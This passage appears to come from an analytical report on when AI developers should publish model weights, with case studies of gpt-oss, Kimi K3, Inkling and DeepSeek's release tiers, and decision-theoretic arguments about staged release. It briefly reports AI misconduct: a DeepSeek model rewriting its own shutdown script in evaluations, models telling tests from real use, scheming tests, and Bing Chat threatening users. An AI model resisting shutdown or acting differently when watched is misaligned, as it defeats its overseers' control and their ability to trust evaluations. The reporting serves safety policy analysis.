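Outsiders don't know the prior probability that OpenAI, Moonshot or Thinking Machines assigned to its model being dangerous, so they can't calculate exactly what the delays were worth. They can still use the running example's values to work out how different a developer's beliefs would have to be to change its best choice. The same approach works for DeepSeek's new release policy, which sets conditions for models the company hasn't yet published.

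### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that in July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its planned open-weight release, for more safety testing. The weights came out in August, so the delay lasted less than two months.

OpenAI had recommended a year earlier that developers test models after modifying them as an attacker might, and it did so with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that the model solves by writing and running code. They trained both versions with reinforcement learning or a similar method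 in which the model practises a task repeatedly, so the results were closer to what a skilled attacker could build than to what an ordinary user would download.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, as defined in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even robust fine-tuning with the company's own advanced training methods did not bring the model to that level. The fine-tuned versions also did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below High.

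The second question was whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might increase biological capabilities slightly. This comparison is more relevant to misuse than the one with o3, because attackers could already modify the other open models but had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use o3.

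A bad result would probably have changed the decision. OpenAI would seem to have had little reason to ask whether the model could reach High if it meant to publish the weights either way, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release. Suppose the tests took two months, caught half of all dangerous models and never raised a false alarm. With the running example's values, they were worth the delay if OpenAI's prior was between 0.9% and 17.6%. Below that range, the tests would have prevented too little harm to justify the delay. Above it, OpenAI should have withheld the weights even after a good result.

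A much longer stage would have been harder to justify. Petropoulos and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. If rivals would have released such models after a month on average, the earlier formula for rival releases implies that a six-month stage would have left society about 1.8 worse off than immediate release. OpenAI could not have known the exact timing, but it knew that several companies were publishing strong open models.

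Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by an internal standard without outside oversight, and that a standard based on existing models shifts as new ones are released. The first objection matters most when a test finds something worrying, because the developer's interests and society's are most likely to differ then. A good result is less suspicious if the company has published its method, since others can repeat the fine-tuning on the public weights, although by then it is too late to stop the release if they get a different result.

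### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for 11 days in July 2026 before it published the weights. The company could learn very little about misuse from those 11 days, whatever it had tested in private.

In the worked example on quiet intervals, a dangerous model leads to one incident every two months and the developer detects a fifth of them. The chance of detecting any incident in 11 days is about 3.5%, so detecting none lowers a 20% prior probability that the model is dangerous only to 19.4%. If misuse is ten times as frequent, the chance of detection rises to 30%. If the developer also detects 80% of incidents, which is more plausible for a hosted model than for public weights, the chance rises to 76%, and detecting none lowers the prior to 5.6%. An 11-day stage can therefore provide useful evidence about spam or crude scams that start on the first day, but not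 about misuse that takes months to discover, as the early Artex attacks did.

But a stage this short also loses very little. With a 5% prior, 11 days of delay lose about 0.7 in the running example, so the stage is worthwhile if it has at least a 1.5% chance of catching a dangerous model and stopping its release. In the worked case it would gain about 0.9 overall. A small change would remove that gain, either a false-alarm rate of 1% or a developer less than 43% likely to act on what the stage finds. If Moonshot had decided to publish the weights whatever happened, only other uses could justify the stage, such as giving hosting companies time to prepare.

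Hosted access reduced the loss further, because K3 needs so much hardware that most people would have had to use it on somebody else's servers anyway. They could already use the model during the 11 days, and had to wait only for a wider choice of providers and the ability to modify it.

The same hardware requirement makes 11 days without reported attacks less reassuring. If a criminal group needs three months to arrange the hardware for K3, its first attack with the downloaded model will come long after the developer lost the ability to withhold the weights.

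Withholding K3 also would not have kept its general level of ability from the public, since closed models had already reached that level, but those models came with their developers' safeguards. To find out whether attackers already had an equally useful substitute, Moonshot would have needed to compare K3 without safeguards to the best open models on specific harmful tasks. Many such tests can be done in 11 days.

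### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made a comparison of this kind before releasing Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do.

The internal evaluations covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of harmful requests, and prompts that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. In the weapons and hacking tests, the company checked both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. In the mixed-media tests, it paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, which can show whether a model refuses too much or too little. The models' results on all of these evaluations were similar to those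 of other open-weight models.

Four outside groups had early access to Inkling, and each looked for different problems. FAR.AI tried to get dangerous help with weapons and hacking from it. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being evaluated. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. This division was probably more useful than having all four repeat the same tests, for the same reason that a second stage is worth more if it can reveal problems the first could not.

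Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. Inkling was no more capable than its competitors, but the company also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising and using it, could make existing dangerous capabilities more accessible. This tests marginal risk better than comparing scores alone, since a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still be easier for an unskilled person to misuse.

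Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company probably started with a low prior, which limits the delay its tests could justify. With the running example's values, even perfect tests would justify a delay of only about 4.5 months for a prior of 1%, 2.3 months for 0.5% and two weeks for 0.1%. The company has not said how much the tests delayed the release. If it ran them while it was still finishing the model, they may not have delayed the release at all, and almost any chance of a useful finding would justify them.

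Some findings could have led Thinking Machines to change the model rather than withhold it. If Handshake AI had found that Inkling responded badly to people at risk of suicide, Thinking Machines could have trained it further and tested it again. The extra training would help even though users can remove it, because most people who talk to a model are not trying to make it worse. An ability to help build a weapon would be harder to fix this way, because the people of most concern would have a strong reason to remove the training.

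For future models, Thinking Machines' rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and let each release inform the next. The steps before full release could include monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. The company says these stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant, and that it might later publish a model it had held back if defences improved.

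The rule is sensible as a guard against both recklessness and needless secrecy, but it leaves out the value of evidence that the developer could still collect. In the running example, immediate release has a positive expected value, so one could say that the evidence supports it, but running the six-month stage first is worth more.

The rule can also favour too much openness when several options are acceptable. Suppose the prior is 7% and permanent hosted access to a safe model is worth 50, as in an earlier example. The expected value is 30 for publishing the weights and 46.5 for hosted access alone. Both options do more good than harm, so the rule favours publishing the weights even though hosted access is better. The rule works better if "supports" means that the evidence makes an option better than every less open alternative, including waiting to learn more.

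### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the file was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, though users had saved copies. It is therefore unclear whether the company still stands by this exact version.

The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the conditions for each of the policy's three tiers.

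| Tier | Model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin; committee approval is also required |

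The frontier here means the leading closed models available through an API. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. A model that is mediocre in general but exceptionally good at hacking would still face the strictest conditions. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek also approves hosting and weight release separately, so it can offer a model through its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights.

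This is a large change from DeepSeek's earlier public practice. The system card for its V3.2 model mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, though the company may have run some without publishing them.

The tiers make sense as a way to decide where testing is worthwhile. Suppose a six-month stage uses staff and computing worth 2 units, an expense the running example has so far ignored. The stage's net gain falls from 11.4 to 9.4, so the developer should still run it. But if a stronger open model already provides nine tenths of both the benefits and the harm, the gain before the testing expense shrinks to a tenth, about 1.1, and the stage loses about 0.9. A lighter procedure for L1 models is therefore reasonable as long as the existing open model can substitute for the new one in the same harmful uses.

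Because the tiers are relative, a model can move down them while DeepSeek waits. A model that equals the frontier today will fall to L2 when closed models improve enough, and to L1 once somebody publishes stronger weights. The move to L1 usually reflects a real fall in marginal risk, but the move to L2 is less reassuring, because a hosted model with safeguards, even a better one, gives most attackers far less freedom than a downloaded one. DeepSeek would still have to analyse the risk and get the committee's approval, but it would no longer need to show a safety margin.

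The margin is the distance between the remaining risk and a red line, a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The red lines follow a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They depend on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin.

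The amount of evidence the policy requires therefore depends on a number that DeepSeek has not given. Suppose the red line is a 10% probability of danger and the developer's prior is 5%. If the required margin is 5 percentage points or less, the developer could release immediately. It would need one quiet six-month stage from the running example for a margin between 5 and 7.8 points, and two for a margin between 7.8 and 9.1. The second stage would lose about 3.8 compared with releasing after the first, so a margin that large needs further justification, such as doubt about the detection rates.

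The size of the margin matters less if DeepSeek can choose it after seeing the results. An ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management, product, operations, safety, legal and policy, must approve any L2 or L3 weight release. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy keeps the teams that evaluate models strictly independent of those that manage releases. That helps protect the test results, but some committee members may still want the release to go ahead. Recording the required margin before testing would make it harder for the committee to accept whatever margin the tests found.

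If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Assessors must also record both the marginal and cumulative contributions a model makes to risk, according to 程. This at least reveals a long series of small increases in risk, which a comparison with the latest rival model would not.

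### What could have changed each decision

The last row of the next table uses the running example's values, so it shows how sensitive each decision is, not what the companies believed.

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | Inkling | DeepSeek policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Malicious fine-tuning and comparison with open models | Hosted use | Internal and outside tests, fine-tuning study | Tests without guardrails and red-line analysis |
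| Finding that could change the decision | High capability, or a large advance on open models | Misuse that surfaces within days | Material risk beyond existing open models | Too small a margin below a red line |
| Delay | Under two months | 11 days | Unknown | No fixed length |
| Existing substitutes | Open models at or near its level on most biology tests | Closed models at its general level | Open models with similar test results | Determine the tier |
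| Delay is worthwhile if | Prior is 0.9% to 17.6%, for tests that catch half of dangerous models | Chance of catching and stopping a dangerous model is at least 1.5%, with a 5% prior | Tests take under 2.3 months, with a 0.5% prior and perfect tests | Required margin is over 5 points, with a 5% prior and a 10% red line |

gpt-oss is the strongest case for delay, because OpenAI looked for a specific dangerous result and could get an answer in weeks. The case for K3's hosted stage depends mostly on whether Moonshot would have stopped the weight release, which can't be inferred from the stage's length.

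### Tests before release and observation during a stage

A test can provide evidence much faster than watching users, because the testers don't have to wait for anyone to misuse the model. Suppose a two-week test is as accurate as the six-month stage in the running example. A model that passes would then have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5%. In the worked case for quiet intervals, reaching 2.2% would take almost nine quiet months.

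At about 2.2%, further observation in that case is also no longer worth the delay. A developer whose model has passed such a test should therefore release the weights without an observation stage, unless it has reason to think the test missed a kind of danger that users would reveal.

Testers can also remove safeguards that would hide a problem during hosted use. Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model at the company's request and published the results in November 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloaded the weights could have run the model without those guardrails, so a hosted stage would have understated how often this could happen after release.

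Observation is better than testing for finding out what people choose to do. OpenAI could measure how capable gpt-oss became after malicious fine-tuning, but not how many people would modify it. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed appeared after the release. Hosted access would not have revealed this either, because people need the weights to make and share such versions. A limited release of weights to outside researchers would have been a poor guide too, since they are not the people most likely to misuse the model.

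Tests also go out of date. Attackers who can't make a model dangerous with today's fine-tuning methods may manage it with better ones next year, when the developer can retest the model but can no longer withhold it. This lowers the share of dangerous models that a test catches. But in the running example, a two-week test with a 5% false-alarm rate is worth the delay even if it catches only just over 12% of dangerous models.

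## When probabilities and harms are disputed

The running example sets the harm of a dangerous release at 900, but nobody can show that this figure is better than 400. At 400, the decision threshold rises from 10% to 20% (100 / 500). With a 5% prior, an alarm then needs a likelihood ratio above 4.75 to change the decision, up from 2.1. An alarm in the six-month stage has a ratio of 12, so the developer should still withhold the weights if one occurs. But the stage is no longer worth running, because it prevents less harm while users lose as much as before by waiting. Running it is worth 71.4, compared with 75 for releasing now.

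| Harm of a dangerous release | Decision threshold | Best choice without a stage | Net gain from the six-month stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | Release | −3.6 |
| 900 | 10% | Release | 11.4 |
| 1,900 | 5% | Either | 41.4 |
| 3,000 | 3.2% | Withhold | 19.4 |
| 10,000 | 1% | Withhold | 0 |

The stage gives a net gain for any harm between about 520 and 3,970. Two people who estimate the harm at 600 and 3,000 should therefore both want the stage, while two who estimate it at 400 and 600 should disagree.

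*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical risk scores are easy to compare but can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. It adds that historical data are especially scarce for unlikely but severe harms, which could make up most of a figure such as 900.

### Harms too rare to measure

The figure of 900 is an average over all the harms a dangerous model might cause, from a wave of fraud to a disaster larger than any on record. Suppose a dangerous release always causes at least 300 in harm, and the chance that the harm exceeds a higher level h is (300 / h)^a. A smaller a makes very large harms more probable.

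| a | Median harm | Average harm | Chance of harm above 30,000 | Best plan with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 476 | 900 | 0.10% | Run the stage |
| 1.1 | 563 | 3,300 | 0.63% | Run the stage |
| 1.05 | 581 | 6,300 | 0.79% | Withhold |
| 1 | 600 | Infinite | 1% | Withhold |

Between the first row and the third, the median harm rises by about a fifth, but the average rises sevenfold. Researchers would need records of dozens of dangerous releases to tell these two cases apart. A six-month stage might produce a few small incidents, from which they could learn almost nothing about the largest incidents.

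*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, describes this problem in climate policy. It considers distributions with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Using 22 studies, Weitzman estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases would have about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but argued that we can't get much better ones from experience, because nobody has observed such a climate.

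Uncertainty about a distribution can raise the probability a researcher should give to extreme values. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, and a researcher knows its average but has to estimate its spread from four measurements. If the researcher treats that estimate as exact, the chance of a value at least five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Allowing for error in the estimate raises the chance to about 1 in 270.

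Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected loss from catastrophe has no limit, so society should spend any amount to reduce the risk even slightly. He called this result the "dismal theorem". To get a usable answer, he put a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution is important but finds that the theorem's conditions exclude many uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about the technicalities. According to Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the two economists mostly agree about the evidence. Both accept that nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are, but Nordhaus takes this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation,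 and Weitzman as a reason to include them. More data would not settle this, because they disagree about which possibilities a policymaker should count.

If a developer counts a catastrophe as an unlimited harm, even a tiny chance that release will cause one gives release an infinite expected loss. Withholding the model also has an infinite expected loss if there is a tiny chance that defenders will fail to prevent a catastrophe because they lack the weights. The calculation then cannot rank the two options, so the developer should state the largest harm it has counted and apply the same limit to both. It should also count only the risk that its release would add. Testing can't measure how likely or severe the most extreme harms are, but it can sometimes show that one route to disaster is much less likely, for example by showing that a maliciously fine-tuned model still can't help design a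 pathogen.

### Rules that need fewer numbers

A worst-case rule needs no probabilities. The developer compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad, which here means withholding (0) instead of releasing (−900). The developer would withhold even if the chance of danger were one in a million, giving up a release worth 100 if safe. A stage would be useless under this rule, because a quiet result never rules out danger completely. The choice also depends on which outcomes people consider. If someone adds a case in which withholding leads to a loss of 1,000, the developer would release under the same rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit uses a worst-case standard more safely, because it guards against what a firm might privately know rather than the worst imaginable harm.

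The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. Bullock (2026) describes a strict version that restricts frontier models until their developers can adequately prove that they are safe. The drawback depends on what counts as proof, and if proof means certainty, no model will ever qualify. Suppose instead that the developer must bring the probability of danger below 1% through independent six-month stages, and any alarm ends the process. It would need two stages without an alarm, and the plan would be worth 58.0, compared with 61.4 for a single stage. To get below 0.1%, it would need five such stages, and the plan would be worth only 28.9.

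Another approach is to choose a plan that does tolerably well under many assumptions. The next table compares three plans under low and high estimates of the prior and the harm.

| Prior and harm | Release now | Release after a quiet stage | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 400 | 95.0 | 81.2 | 0 |
| 1% and 3,000 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 0 |
| 10% and 400 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 0 |
| 10% and 3,000 | −210.0 | −44.8 | 0 |
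| Largest shortfall from the best plan | 210.0 | 44.8 | 95.0 |

The stage never falls far short of the best plan, so it is the most robust of the three. But this ranking depends on which assumptions someone chooses to include. If the table also included a 10% prior with a harm of 10,000, the stage's largest shortfall would rise to 325 and withholding would come out best. Commey's results also changed with the ranges allowed for each input.

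Winter and Bullock (2026) apply a similar idea to government in *Radical Optionality*. They recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Bullock's examples include whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and hiring more experts. He argues that people with most worldviews should prefer this approach to the status quo, though he concedes that libertarians may fear governments will misuse the new powers. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also favours policies that increase option value and work across as many timelines as possible. Bullock's measures are easier to defend than a delayed release because they hardly slow anyone down, but they don't settle when a government should use its new capacity or when a developer should stop waiting.

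A developer can also work with a range of probabilities instead of a single prior. With a range of 2% to 15%, releasing now is worth 80 at the low end and −50 at the high end, so it is better than withholding in part of the range and worse in the rest. Releasing after a quiet stage is worth 74.7 at the low end and 17.1 at the high end, so it is always better than withholding. The developer can therefore rule out withholding immediately, but can't yet decide whether to run the stage, because releasing now is slightly better for priors below about 2.9%. That decision needs a further rule, such as choosing the plan with the best result at 15%, which favours the stage.

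### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. Tests before release only partly solve this, because their results don't reliably predict what happens in the real world and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

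Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* during a dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. They argue that policymakers should require "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting highly committal policies, because major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They also want more research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm after release.

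*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting the evidence it requires. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. For example, the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes rule out only a failure rate above 28%, with 95% confidence, by the method behind the rule of three.

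Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. They object that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry affiliations it did not disclose. These undisclosed affiliations are a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The main proposal from Casper and colleagues separates rules about what developers may do with AI systems ("substantive" regulation) from rules about how they do it ("process" regulation). A ban on releasing certain weights is substantive, while a duty to register models, assess risks or report incidents is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it strengthens the case for process rules, because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules. They respond to the objection that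 these could lead to stricter laws by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

Both sides want more evidence, so they disagree less in practice than they seem to. For weight release, they also need to decide which action requires strong evidence, since publishing weights is at least as big a commitment as forbidding their release. A standard of proof that ignores the stakes can allow a release with an expected loss or block a beneficial one. If a regulator could stop a release only by showing that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, an alarm in the running example would not be enough. It raises the probability of danger to only 38.7%, so the developer could release the weights despite an expected loss of 294. If the developer instead had to show that the model was 99% likely to be safe, a quiet stage would not be enough, and users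 would lose a release worth 66.6.

### Choosing assumptions to fit a plan

A developer that wants to release now can justify doing so by making small adjustments to its estimates. For example, it could use a prior of 4% instead of 5%, a harm of 750 instead of 900 and a monthly loss of 2.5 instead of 2. None of these changes would look unreasonable, but together they turn the stage's net gain of 11.4 into a loss of 0.5.

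Someone who wants to keep waiting can do the same. If the assumed harm is 3,000, the developer should run three stages before release, even if all are quiet. But if a critic may raise the assumed harm after each quiet stage, no number of stages will be enough.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tse and colleagues, who expect such differences because developers tolerate different levels of risk, recommend weighing a model's risks against society's ability to absorb harm in one overall judgement, instead of setting a separate test for each factor. This avoids false precision, but it makes it easier for assessors to reach the answer they already favour.

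It would help if someone other than the developer chose the most disputed inputs. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds and often leave out a safety margin. An AI regulator could publish a range of harm estimates for each type of dangerous capability before developers test their models. It could also require developers to use the same figures for their own models as for their rivals', so that a company could not call a competitor's release reckless and its own equivalent release safe.

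### What people can settle without agreeing on the numbers

People who disagree about a model's danger may still agree on what to do after a test. In the running example, people whose priors are between 0.8% and 18.8% should all want to release the weights after a quiet six-month stage and withhold them after an alarm, even if they disagree about whether the stage is worth the delay. This requires them to accept the same detection rates, false-alarm rate and payoffs, so they should settle those before the stage begins.

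Bommasani and colleagues propose a similar "blueprint" for governments, which would match possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. They argue that people could make progress on the right response even if they can't agree on how likely each finding is. A developer planning to release weights could publish a short list of results that would stop the release, along with the date on which it will make its decision if none of them appears. Once these are public, it is harder to explain away a listed result, or to demand another stage if none has appeared by that date.

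A developer can also calculate which disagreement is worth resolving. In each row of the next table, two values are equally likely and average to the figure in the running example. The last column shows how much the developer would gain by learning, without any delay, which value was right before deciding whether to run the stage.

| Disputed input | Possible values | Net gain from the stage | Gain from settling the dispute first |
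|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% or 9% | −10.8 or 33.7 | 5.4 |
| Harm | 400 or 1,400 | −3.6 or 26.4 | 1.8 |
| Monthly loss from delay | 1 or 3 | 16.8 or 6.0 | 0 |

Research on the prior would help most, because a developer that learned the prior was 1% could skip the stage. The developer should run the stage whichever estimate of the monthly loss is correct, so research on that loss would not help.

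If the most important dispute is about the harm, breaking the estimate into steps may show where people differ. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods that divide an attack into a sequence of events and estimate how much AI changes each one. For ransomware, analysts could estimate how many criminal groups would use the model, how many more victims they would reach and how much each victim would lose. Two people who put the total at 400 and 1,400 might disagree only about the number of groups, which they could then investigate.
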